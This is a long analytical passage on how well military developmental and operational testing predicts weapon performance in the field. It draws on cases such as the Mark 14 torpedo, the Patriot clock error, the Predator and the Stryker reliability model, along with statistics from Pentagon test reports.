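These faults hid one another. A torpedo that passed far below its target did not properly test either exploder. By the time submariners measured the depth error in the summer of 1942, by firing torpedoes through nets, Pacific Fleet submarines had already fired over 800 torpedoes, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. Crews then set their torpedoes to run shallower, and some began to explode as much as 50 feet short of the target. Submariners thought this happened to about 10% of their shots, while the Bureau estimated no more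 than 2%. On July 24, 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic feature. Torpedoes then relied on the contact exploder alone, and the full number of duds became apparent. On the same day, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only its first two salvos exploded.

Newport had missed the depth error because its recording instrument had the same error. Both the recorder and the torpedo's depth control calculated depth from water pressure, and both measured that pressure in places where it did not correspond to the true depth, so the records looked correct. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, but when the nets showed a different depth from the recorder, the staff believed the recorder.

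The practice torpedoes also carried a buoyant head, instead of a warhead, so that crews could recover them. This head no longer matched the warhead after the Bureau increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, which made the real torpedo heavier and caused it to run deeper. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody checked how far under they went.

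The Navy had tested the magnetic exploder against a real hull in 1926, when the first shot sank an old submarine. It made no other destructive test of the device before the war. By the formula in the previous section, one success in one trial supports a reliability of only 20% at 80% confidence. Most of the remaining tests took place at a single magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies across the oceans where submarines would fight. Newport had found the contact exploder's firing-pin problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring. Engineers then made the torpedo faster, which canceled the improvement, and no one found out until the war.

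The depth error and the duds therefore arose mainly because engineers changed one part of the torpedo without adequately checking its effect on another. The magnetic exploder's faults also depended on the conditions of use. The fleet exercises used ordinary crews and real ships, as an operational test would, but left out the warhead and the explosion. A few firings of complete torpedoes through nets would probably have revealed a consistent ten-foot error. Early explosions would have taken more shots to find. If they occurred 10% of the time, 20 independent shots would have had an 88% chance of producing at least one, but at the Bureau's figure of 2% the chance would have been 33%. In 1943 the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until someone had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

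Combat reports can also be unreliable, especially when crews have to judge results through a periscope at night. In mid-1943 one official report listed nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 firings, a figure that Rowland and Boyd reject as untrue. Submarine crews in the Pacific claimed 211 sinkings in 1942, but a postwar analysis of Japanese records reduced the number to 109, according to Defense Media Network.

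### The AIM-7 Sparrow missile

American fighters in Vietnam carried the AIM-7 Sparrow, a missile that homed in on the launching aircraft's radar signal reflected off the target. The F-4, the main American fighter for most of the war, at first had no internal cannon, so its crews depended entirely on missiles (Duddy, 2025, *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam*).

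In 1968 the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its air-to-air missiles were doing so poorly. Naval Air Systems Command published his team's findings as *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report. The team divided a Sparrow shot into stages and compared success rates in tests of newly made missiles, in firings by the fleet in the United States, and in combat.

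| Stage that must succeed | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system | 0.87 | 0.57 | Not known separately |
| Missile | 0.82 | 0.65 | Not known separately |
| Control system and missile together | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Firing of the missile's motor | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Aircrew's part in the shot | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
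| **All stages** | **0.57** | **0.23** | **0.13** |

The overall figures come from multiplying the success rates of the stages, as in Lusser's rule. The Sparrow's overall success rate had fallen by more than half before combat. Most of that drop came from the aircraft's control system and the missile itself. The factory-level tests had been a poor guide to how either would perform. The review team criticized those tests for concentrating on the missile instead of the whole system and for not simulating combat conditions.

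Most of the further loss between fleet firings and combat came from the aircrew's part of the shot. Designers had optimized the Sparrow for large bombers flying straight at high altitude. Over North Vietnam, crews fired it at small fighters turning at low altitude, often from positions where it could not hit. The F-4's displays made the pilot look down into the cockpit during a fight, and the missile took about five seconds to launch. Squadrons also flew bombing missions, which left less time to train for air combat. The "aircrew" row therefore includes the effects of design and training as well as individual mistakes.

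Motor failures were a separate problem and a fairly clear case of poor integration. A quarter of attempted combat shots misfired, which the team blamed mainly on adapting a missile meant for a launch rail to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft.

The Ault Report is not entirely consistent about which cause mattered most. It names the missile's design for use against high-altitude bombers as a primary reason for the disappointing combat results in one place, but gives more weight to poor reliability and maintenance in another. The table supports reliability as the larger cause overall, although its three columns may cover different periods and versions of the missile. Hit counts also differ between sources. CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article on the website of a defense research center, gives 27 hits in 340 launches (8%) for the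 bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, and a hit rate of 11% for 1972 and 1973.

Fleet firings at home were close to an operational test, and they revealed the lower reliability. Finding the rest of the shortfall would have required firing at small, maneuvering fighters. An operational test faithfully based on the bomber mission would have missed it, because testers can represent a weapon's use only as well as planners have foreseen it.

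### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defense battery that should have engaged it never fired. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), this was because the battery's computer made a small error in handling time, and the error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

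After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that area, called the range gate. The prediction used the Scud's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software had to convert the count into seconds. But one-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. If one bit is used for the sign, 23 remain for the fraction, and cutting off the rest loses this much at every tick:

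0.1 − 838,860 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the error reaches 0.3433 seconds, which matches GAO's figure. GAO's distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 meters per second. At that speed, the error moves the range gate by 687 meters.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
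| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50/20), and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds at about 3,750 miles per hour. The shift is also proportional to the target's speed, so for the same running time it was two and a half times as large for a Scud as for a target flying at 1,500 miles per hour. Software that was tolerable in the use its designers had expected therefore failed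 in the Gulf. The conditions of use were the main cause, though a stricter specification for running time would also have exposed the error.

A test that followed the original plan and moved the battery every few hours would probably have missed the fault, however realistic it was. A single run of more than 20 hours against a simulated Scud could have found it, because this error does not depend on chance. The Army ran an endurance test after the attack.

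Field use revealed the problem in time for the Army to act. The project office received the Israeli data on February 11 and released corrected software on February 16. Officials assumed that American crews were running their systems for less than eight hours at a stretch, and they did not calculate how long a Patriot could run before it became ineffective. A message on February 21 warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

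### What chosen failures cannot show

These four weapons are well known because they failed, which limits what anyone can infer from them. They show that a weapon can pass developmental tests and then do badly, and some of the ways this happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many weapons passed the same kinds of test and then worked, and successful weapons rarely lead to a Senate inquiry or a special review.

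The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a strategy much like the Sergeant York's, with existing technology, a 32-month competition, a combined developmental and operational test, and early low-rate production. The system entered service in March 1983, just over six years after the program began and only four months late. GAO gave some likely reasons for the different outcomes. The rocket launcher needed no radar and did not engage moving targets, and the Army had set aside time for an operational test of production units before full-rate production. With only two programs and several differences between them, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. Because both programs used mature parts and a fast schedule, someone who studied only one of them might blame those choices for its failure or credit them for its success.

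Hindsight causes a similar problem with warning signs. In a 1938 exercise off California, for example, a destroyer command found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their heads from a seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau of Ordnance's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. Historians had a reason to search the Mark 14's records for clues like the mud, which now looks obvious, but nobody searches as hard through the records of a torpedo that worked.

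Studying only the weapons that failed can make warnings in test records look more predictive than they are. Suppose that 10 of 100 weapons fail in use, and that all 10 had a serious warning in their test records, but so did 45 of the 90 that succeeded. A study of the failures alone would find a warning every time. But an official who saw an equally serious warning in a new program could expect failure only about 18% of the time, because only 10 of the 55 weapons with such warnings failed.

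Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, warned that some of the published stories about the weapon might not be true. In popular accounts, its turret once swung toward a stand full of senior officers, and its radar mistook a latrine fan for a target.

Focusing on famous cases can hide failures as well as exaggerate how common they are. Many weapons never face the enemy the military bought them to fight, so some that count as successes may have undiscovered faults like the Sparrow's. If the Patriot had stayed in Europe and moved every few hours, its clock error might never have become known outside the project office. Known failures could therefore make developmental tests look either worse or better at prediction than they are, and adding more famous cases would not show which.

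## Cases in which fielded systems did better than testing indicated

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that the Air Force bought for reconnaissance. Just before the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the drone was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Within months, officers who had used it in the war praised it, and the Bush administration asked Congress for money to buy 22 more.

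### What the Predator test found

The *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) describes a Predator system as four aircraft, a ground station from which crews flew them, and a satellite link. The program began in 1994 as a technology demonstration, and after the demonstration ended, the Air Force kept its aircraft deployed almost continuously. In 1997 the Air Force wrote more ambitious requirements, including that a unit keep a Predator over an area 400 nautical miles from its base for 75% of the time, not counting time lost to weather.

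The Air Force's operational test agency ran the initial operational test in Nevada in October 2000, with one complete system and 58 people. The results suggested that a unit could cover a distant area about 60% of the time. That figure depended on a confusing procedure for replacing one aircraft with another in flight. The Air Force had developed the procedure solely for the test and restricted it soon afterwards. Errors in locating targets were about twice the allowed size. The drone could not operate in rain. It also needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours.

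Bad weather and lost range time cut the test's flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned, and a safety concern kept crews from using the wings with de-icing equipment. DOT&E still considered the test adequate for its conclusions.

The Air Force's testers judged the Predator less harshly based on the same test events. They called it effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties," and suitable despite continuing reliability problems. DOT&E agreed about the limitations but thought they substantially impaired the missions in the requirements document. As with the Sergeant York, much of the disagreement was about the standard the system should meet.

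### What the Predator did in Afghanistan

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) describes how the Predator drone worked with AC-130 gunships, aircraft that fire guns at ground targets. Over Kosovo in 1999, Predator video went to an operations center, whose staff relayed details to pilots, usually by voice. For Afghanistan, the military gave the gunships terminals that received the video directly. Crews could study a target on the way and open fire without first circling to get oriented. A senior officer said that a gunship working with a Predator hit nearly everything it aimed at after the first practice round.

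This evidence is favorable but weak. Most of the officers were anonymous, the magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and nobody gave a measured success rate. The magazine also cautioned that claims about armed Predators might be overstated.

The war also confirmed several of the test's findings, including those about the Predator's main faults. At least three Predators crashed in the region, two of them because ice formed on their wings in clouds. They were flying low enough to ice up because their sensors could not produce good images from 25,000 feet. According to AccessWDUN (2002), one in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed within six months.

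They had learned less about its value to other units. Nobody asked for the opinions of the aircrews and planners who would use the images, and the test did not include sending video by satellite to distant users. Much of the praise in Afghanistan was for this use.

The mission had changed as well. DOT&E already knew that deployed Predators seemed more successful than the one tested in Nevada, and it attributed the difference largely to commanders who gave them tasks well within their known limits, and partly to operators who had found ways around their deficiencies. It also expected a deployed unit to be able to do surveillance, reconnaissance and damage assessment if neither weather nor enemy threats interfered. Watching a convoy for a gunship is much closer to that than to providing continuous coverage 400 miles away in any weather. A drone can also circle a target and give its crew repeated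 looks, so a low success rate for one look understates what the crew can achieve.

Modifications also contributed to the Predator's better performance in the field. The Nevada test covered only the baseline reconnaissance system, as the office noted in its 2003 entry *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*. In 2001 the Air Force showed that a Predator could launch the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, and 12 of 16 test missiles scored direct hits on old tanks. The Air Force called this work experimental and did not give DOT&E the results. The October 2000 test could not have shown how well an armed Predator would do, because no one had yet put a missile on one. By 2004 the Air Force's fact sheet, *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, listed attack and armed reconnaissance as the armed version's primary mission.

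Finally, users accepted faults they would not have tolerated in a piloted aircraft. A Predator cost about $2.5 million and carried no crew. In an October 2001 Pentagon briefing preserved by FAS, an official called such drones "attritable," meaning the military could accept losing them. DOT&E had judged the Predator against written requirements, but commanders could compare it with satellites and spy planes whose pictures were often days old.

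The available evidence does not show exactly how much each factor contributed, but the easier mission and the new equipment probably account for much of the apparent gap between the Predator's performance in testing and in war. An official who read only the verdict would have expected too little of the Predator, but one who read the detailed findings would have had a fairly good idea of where it would be useful and what would make it crash.

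### Fighters with and without a shared data link

The Predator's equipment, mission and users all changed at about the same time. Much less changed in a mid-1990s trial of F-15 fighters, which the Air Force ran at the request of Congress. The trial compared F-15s whose pilots could share information only by voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a digital network that automatically shares aircraft positions. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, analyzed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

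Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties, or individual flights, as part of their regular training. Groups of two to eight F-15s, directed by a large radar aircraft, fought simulated battles against equal or larger groups of up to 16 opponents. The opponents had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout. The table gives the average number of opponents shot down for each F-15 lost.

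| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

F-15s made up 24% of the aircraft shot down by day when they had only voice communication, and 11% when they had the link.

The radio channel is a bottleneck because only one person can speak on it at a time, and a speaker can describe about three aircraft positions in ten seconds. In a battle with four fighters on each side and one radar aircraft, describing all nine would take about 30 seconds. RAND's analysts considered a position of little use after ten seconds, because a fast jet would have moved too far. Pilots also had to turn what they heard into a mental map while listening for the next report. Link 16 has 128 time slots per second, each of which can carry one aircraft's position, and it shows the positions on a screen in every cockpit.

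Pilots then changed how they fought. A wingman, who would normally guard the leader, could also attack. Pilots could maneuver into a good position before their own radars had detected the enemy. In one form of ambush, a fighter chased an opponent toward other F-15s that were waiting with their radars off. The gain came from both the link and the new tactics, so a test in which pilots had the link but had to keep their old tactics would probably have shown a smaller gain.

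This is useful evidence about how connecting systems affects their performance. Both groups had the same aircraft and missiles, so testing each F-15 alone against its specifications would have shown no difference between them. Connections can make a whole less reliable than one would expect from its parts, as in the earlier example with 45 interfaces, but here a connection made one group much more capable. However, the trial compared two groups in use with each other, not with an earlier prediction, so it does not show that the F-15s did better than predicted.

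RAND's explanation of the gain is less well supported than the kill ratios. Its analysts had no data on how pilots made decisions during the battles. They formally interviewed only two pilots, discussed the findings with four more, and modeled the opening of a single four-against-four engagement. RAND had also helped the Pentagon develop the framework that the study was meant to try out, and the study's sponsor had a stake in the idea that networks increase combat power.

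The kill ratios come from training flights in which no one fired live missiles, and differences between pilots or scenarios may explain part of the gap. The F-15s' advantage would probably have been smaller if their opponents had also had a data link.

The Royal Air Force had a similar result. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, its best pilots had never done better than a draw against F-15Cs. After one squadron received Link 16 and developed new tactics, it beat F-15Cs that had only voice radio by about four to one.

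### The Abrams tank's gun

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity projected how often the M1A1 Abrams tank's 120-millimeter gun would hit its targets. It later compared those projections with the gun's performance in the war and made a preliminary finding that the gun had been more accurate than expected, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992).

The Army's analysts gave several reasons why the tank did better than projected. Its sights let crews engage Iraqi tanks from long distances through smoke, fog and sandstorms. The war was also short, so soldiers and equipment wore down less, and crews were well trained and had tanks in good condition. Only the first reason is mainly about the tank itself. The projections may have been about right for a longer war with tired crews and worn guns.

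GAO reported the direction of the difference but not its size, so the case supports only a modest conclusion about accuracy. Units reported more than 90% of their Abrams ready for combat throughout the ground war, but this figure can't show that the tank exceeded its peacetime reliability record, because units counted any tank that could move, shoot and communicate. In peacetime, they would have had to apply the stricter criteria in the maintenance manuals.

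Other results were less favorable. High fuel consumption, faulty fuel pumps and air filters clogged with sand limited the tank's range. Many units had used up some of their spare parts by the end of the 100-hour ground war, and Army logistics staff thought that a longer war could have caused serious problems. An overall verdict of success does not show when a tank did better than predicted on one measure but had trouble on another.

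### A bomb that functioned as intended

The GBU-57 is a 30,000-pound bomb designed to destroy deeply buried bunkers. American bombers dropped it on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Pentagon's operational test office stated in its 2025 annual report that the bomb had functioned as intended. That is a narrower kind of success than the attack achieving its purpose.

A bomb like this functions correctly if it reaches the aim point, survives the impact, penetrates the ground and explodes at the right moment. Its effect on the target also depends on the depth of the bunker, the rock above it, the strength of its walls and the accuracy of the planners' information. If a tunnel is deeper than the planners believed, a bomb can work perfectly and leave it intact. If the enemy has already moved the important equipment elsewhere, destroying the tunnel may set back its program very little.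 A bomb can also malfunction by exploding too early and still block the only entrance.

Combat has provided evidence that the GBU-57 functioned correctly, but evidence of its effect is harder to get because someone has to find out what happened underground. Without that information, correct functioning does not show whether the bomb did better, worse or about as well as its tests had indicated. There was the same gap between the Sergeant York's specifications and its mission, although the evidence in that case did not come from combat.

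### Why surplus performance seldom reaches the record

Most tests determine whether a system meets a threshold. If a contract requires a radar to detect a drone at 10 kilometers, a radar that detects one at 14 kilometers may get the same mark in the summary as one that barely passes. DOT&E's yearly totals also don't show whether a system was much better than it needed to be. In fiscal year 2004, for example, DOT&E sent Congress full-production reports on 14 systems and found two of them not effective and seven not suitable.

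Small tests can also fail to distinguish good systems from excellent ones. In the earlier example, 16 trials without a failure were enough to support a reliability of 0.9 at 80% confidence. A system with a true reliability of 0.95 would pass such a test 44% of the time and one with 0.999 would pass 98% of the time, but any system that passed would have the same record of 16 successes. Supporting a reliability of 0.99 at the same confidence would take 161 trials without a failure, and a program manager whose weapon has already passed has little reason to pay for them.

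Thomas Christie, who became director of the office in 2001, wanted its reports to describe what a system had demonstrated so far instead of only passing or failing it at the end of development. The office also used comparisons. For the F-22 fighter, it described a plan to have F-22s escort attack aircraft, measure how well the attack went, and compare the results with those of F-15s flying similar missions. Such a comparison can show how much a new system adds even when it fails a written requirement. Commanders might have learned more from a similar comparison between the Predator and the older sources of imagery than they did from the verdict.

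After a weapon enters service, investigators mostly study failures, as they did with the Sparrow and the Patriot. When a weapon does well, its users usually have more urgent work than finding out why. Services and manufacturers do publicize successes, but favorable accounts are no substitute for measured performance. For example, GAO noted in *Desert Shield/Storm Products*, a guide to its work on the Gulf War, that the Patriot had been less effective than first reported and that the data could not conclusively establish its success rate.

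Even a careful investigator may start too late, because users often need months or years to discover what a system does well. By then they may have added equipment, changed their tactics and stopped giving it the tasks it does badly. The Predator that impressed officers in 2001 was different from the one in the Nevada test. To measure how much better a system did than testing indicated, someone would have had to record a numerical prediction for the original version, track each change, and collect results from missions that went well. Threshold tests rarely require any of this, so their records are poor evidence that a system cannot do something, a claim that depends on the most the system can do.

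## What the records of many programs show

Testers judged about half of the weapon programs that completed an initial operational test between 2000 and roughly 2007 to be ineffective, unsuitable or both. This figure is from the Defense Science Board (2008), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The Pentagon had asked it why so many programs were doing badly at a stage for which developmental testing should have prepared them. Because the count includes programs that did well, it shows roughly how common such failures were, which a few famous cases cannot do.

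### Counting programs

A program counted in the failing half if testers found it either ineffective or unsuitable. DiPetto (2008) used the same definition in a Pentagon briefing, *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, and added that as many as 80% of systems in some categories of equipment were unsuitable. In 264 Navy operational test events between fiscal year 1999 and May 2007, testers found an average of 85.6% of programs effective and 67.4% suitable. These averages imply that at most about 14% of programs were both ineffective and unsuitable, and that between 33% and 47% were at least one of the two.

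Reliability was the most common problem. The National Research Council's 2015 panel reported on 52 evaluations that the Pentagon's operational test office sent to Congress from 2006 to 2011. Half of the systems missed their reliability threshold and the office judged 30% unsuitable, but all 52 went into full-rate production. A system can miss its reliability threshold and still be suitable overall because the office judges suitability on several qualities together.

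| Period | What analysts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of the costliest programs | 41% met the reliability requirement |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the costliest programs | 20% met the reliability requirement |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of the Army's costliest systems | About a third met the reliability requirement |
| 1999–2007 | Navy operational test events (264) | 86% effective, 67% suitable |
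| 2000 to about 2007 | Programs that completed an initial operational test | About 50% both effective and suitable |
| 2006–2011 | Evaluations sent to Congress (52) | 50% met the reliability threshold, 30% unsuitable |

Some of these rows count tests and others count programs or systems, so they do not form a single series. The panel also heard that only 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their required reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the failure rates of 59% and 80% in the first two rows. Some systems may have failed an early test and passed a later one, which could explain the difference. The yearly figures also vary. In fiscal year 2011, 9 of 15 systems (60%) missed their thresholds, compared with between 25% and 46% in the three years before.

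The Defense Science Board found in 2000 that 80% of recent Army systems in operational tests had not reached even half of their required reliability, a finding the National Research Council repeated in its 2006 report.

### Why so many fell short

From about 1980 to the mid-1990s, the services relied on a practice called reliability growth, in which engineers tested a system from the start of its development, looked for the cause of each failure, corrected the design and tested again. The Defense Science Board found that most programs dropped this practice in the mid-to-late 1990s, while Congress was cutting the acquisition workforce and the Pentagon was replacing military standards with commercial ones. Between 1991 and 2007, the Army's developmental testing workforce shrank from 1,836 soldiers to 61 and from 5,610 civilian employees to 3,076, though it gained about 1,500 contractors. The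 soldiers had recent field experience, so the Army lost most of the testers who best resembled the eventual users.

The board's main conclusion was that systems started out too unreliable and improved too little, and that no amount of testing could make up for a program that had not planned for reliability from the beginning. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that failures increased after the cuts, and weapons were also becoming more complex and more dependent on software in the same years. The Pentagon began an effort to improve reliability in 2008. Even so, IDA, a research institute that works for the Department of Defense, found in 2015 that only about half of the systems under oversight met their reliability requirements. That doesn't show that the effort failed, since large programs take many years and some of these systems predated it.

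The board also found that many of the failures were no surprise. Each service holds a review before the initial operational test to decide whether a system is ready. These reviews usually identified the shortcomings, and the official who certified the system usually knew the risk well. Even so, serious suitability problems rarely delayed a test, because money was short, officials gave low priority to upkeep, and units at war needed new equipment. Since the earlier evidence was correct in such cases and officials went ahead anyway, the share of programs in which developmental testing misled people is probably well below 50%.

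The National Research Council's 2015 panel agreed that operational failures could generally be traced to low reliability in the earliest developmental tests. But it found that developmental tests often overstated reliability, partly because they were scripted and seldom used typical crews. The Pentagon also did not require developmental and operational tests to define a failure in the same way. The council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes the "scoring conference," in which six to eight people, including representatives of the program manager, decide which events count as failures. If one conference excludes a breakdown as the crew's mistake and a later one counts the same kind of breakdown, the system's measured reliability will fall even though the system has not changed.

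The council's 2006 report gave a rough rule that a system's average time to first failure is only a quarter to half as long in operational tests as in developmental ones. Suppose a vehicle has to run for 100 hours between failures. Engineers repair faults until it averages 110 hours in developmental testing, and the program manager reports that it has met its goal. If the same ratio applies, soldiers will get only 28 to 55 hours between failures. To reach 100 hours in their hands, the vehicle would have to average 200 to 400 hours in developmental testing. Program offices use mathematical models to project how reliability will grow with more testing, but these models assume that operating conditions stay the same, so they can't predict the drop when soldiers take over.

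Incentives may widen the gap. According to the National Research Council's 2006 report, programs with early failures risked losing money to programs that seemed to have no problems, which encouraged managers to test under mild conditions. The 1998 report pointed out that programs in serious trouble may have the smallest test budgets, because their managers need the money for development.

### The case for combining data

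If developmental results are too high by a fairly predictable amount, testers can correct and use them. The extra data would help, because an operational test usually lasts a few months at most and may produce only a handful of failures. In 1998 the National Research Council supported combining developmental and operational tests and using information from every sound source. It wanted the Pentagon to treat testing as a continuous process of gathering information, with operational testing as one part.

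The council's 2006 report applied this to weapons that the military buys in successive versions. It described a full operational test of every version as unrealistic and recommended saving such tests for major upgrades and new capabilities. For smaller changes, testers could combine data from component tests, developmental tests, and earlier versions in the field. Government testers would also need contractors' data, which companies often treated as proprietary. The report still described operational testing as the only way to verify that a system was effective and suitable. It also called for developmental tests to be more realistic and more severe, which would make them more like operational tests.

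### The Stryker model

The Stryker is a family of wheeled armored vehicles that includes an infantry carrier, a commander's vehicle and an ambulance. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues combined data from developmental and operational tests of eight versions in 2003. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between "system aborts," failures that take a vehicle out of service or keep it from entering service.

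In developmental testing, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In the two-week operational test, representative soldiers drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles. The roads and mission lengths also differed. The operational result alone was just below the requirement, but pooling the two sets without correction would give one abort every 1,304 miles, comfortably above it, because three-quarters of the miles were developmental.

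The study's model allows for a change between the stages. Let T be the distance a vehicle of version j travels before its next abort. The chance that it travels at least t miles is

Developmental test: P(T > t) = exp[−(t / ηⱼ)^β]

Operational test: P(T > t) = exp[−(t / (δηⱼ))^β]

Here ηⱼ sets the typical distance between aborts for each version of the vehicle, and β describes how the risk of an abort changes as the miles add up. The term δ describes how reliability changes between stages. A δ of 1 means the vehicles are equally reliable in both, and a δ of 0.5 means they go half as far between aborts in the operational test. The model also includes runs that ended without an abort, since they show that the vehicle could go at least that far.

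The estimate of δ was 0.83, a 17% drop in reliability, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.26. Under the model, there was an 83% probability that the vehicles were less reliable in the operational test. A drop is therefore likely, but the data are compatible with no drop or an improvement. Dickinson and colleagues mention that drops of 20 to 50% are typical for vehicle programs, so the Stryker's estimated drop was slightly smaller than usual.

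The simple averages suggest a larger drop, of about a third. The model's figure is probably smaller because its estimate of β is 0.74, and a value below 1 means that an abort is most likely soon after the previous one. The operational test had more short runs, so more of its miles fell in that risky period.

Combining the data helps most for versions with few aborts. The model assumes the eight values of ηⱼ come from a common distribution, so results for one version affect the estimates for the others. The table gives estimated miles between aborts in operational conditions, with 95% intervals.

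| Version | Operational miles | Aborts | Operational data alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 1,967 | 0 | No estimate (at least 657) | 2,529 (751–7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer vehicle | 3,771 | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |

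The commander's vehicle shows the benefit of combining data. Its operational estimate of 8,494 miles is based on a single abort, and no vehicle went much beyond 2,000 miles in that test. In developmental testing, the same version averaged about 2,200 miles. The combined estimate of 2,664 miles is much more believable, and its interval is far narrower. The medical evacuation vehicle had no developmental data, so its estimate depends almost entirely on data from the other versions.

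The engineer vehicle averaged 717 miles between aborts in developmental testing and 290 in the operational test, a drop of 60%. But the model applies the same δ to every version, which raises the vehicle's operational estimate to 608 miles, above the whole interval from the operational data alone. If, for example, soldiers put much more strain on this version's mine-clearing equipment than the developmental testers had, the combined estimate would partly hide the problem. The infantry carrier's estimate also rises, from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it. Some of these changes come from a different assumption about β, since the estimates from operational data alone treat the risk of an abort as constant. A model could give each version its own δ, but with so few aborts it would lose much of the precision that combining the data was meant to provide.

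The study did not compare its estimates with the Stryker's later reliability in the field, so it shows a gain in precision more clearly than a gain in accuracy. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) applied several such methods to the Stryker data and measured how each assumption affected the results. It found the approach promising but stressed that testers must be able to justify their assumptions.

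Combining data is also easier for measures of suitability than for measures of effectiveness or survivability. A 2004 National Academies study of the Stryker's tests noted that suitability measures often do not depend on the situation. If a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport plane during a training exercise, it will also fit during a war. Effectiveness and survivability usually do depend on the situation, including what the enemy does. A single correction like δ would be much harder to defend for the share of missions a unit completes than for the vehicle's reliability, because a new enemy tactic could change that share without affecting reliability.

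### The record to 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) gives the most recent totals. From fiscal year 2016 to 2024, the office found 89 of 167 systems effective (53%) and 77 of 159 suitable (48%). In fiscal year 2025, it found 4 of 11 effective (36%) and 3 of 13 suitable (23%). It rated four of the seven remaining systems partially effective and three ineffective. The suitability results were worse, with two of the ten remaining systems rated partially suitable and eight unsuitable.

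The apparent sharp decline in effectiveness and suitability in 2025 is based on few systems. If every system had the same 53% chance of being effective as in the earlier years, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective about a fifth of the time. At the earlier rate for suitability, three or fewer out of 13 would be suitable about 6% of the time. The office found 6 of 12 systems survivable in 2025, up from 40 of 132 (30%) in the previous nine years.

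The tests were often incomplete. DOT&E considered testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some systems had gone to users before any operational test, and some test articles did not match what users received. DOT&E found familiar faults, including immature software, poor reliability, unreliable networks and insufficient training.

### A jammer that was effective but unsuitable

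The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band is a pair of pods that the Navy's EA-18G aircraft carries under its wings to disrupt enemy radar and communications. In April 2023 the Navy official responsible for the program certified it as ready for its initial operational test. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, blocked the test from starting because the system was too immature, according to its report *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB)*. The test ran from July to December 2024, and the Navy deployed the jammer with a squadron that July.

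The office concluded that the new jammer was at least as effective as the older AN/ALQ-99 against the threats in the test, and in some cases better. It also concluded that the jammer was not suitable for supporting operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. Both findings can be true because a jammer can perform well when it is in working order and still break down too often.

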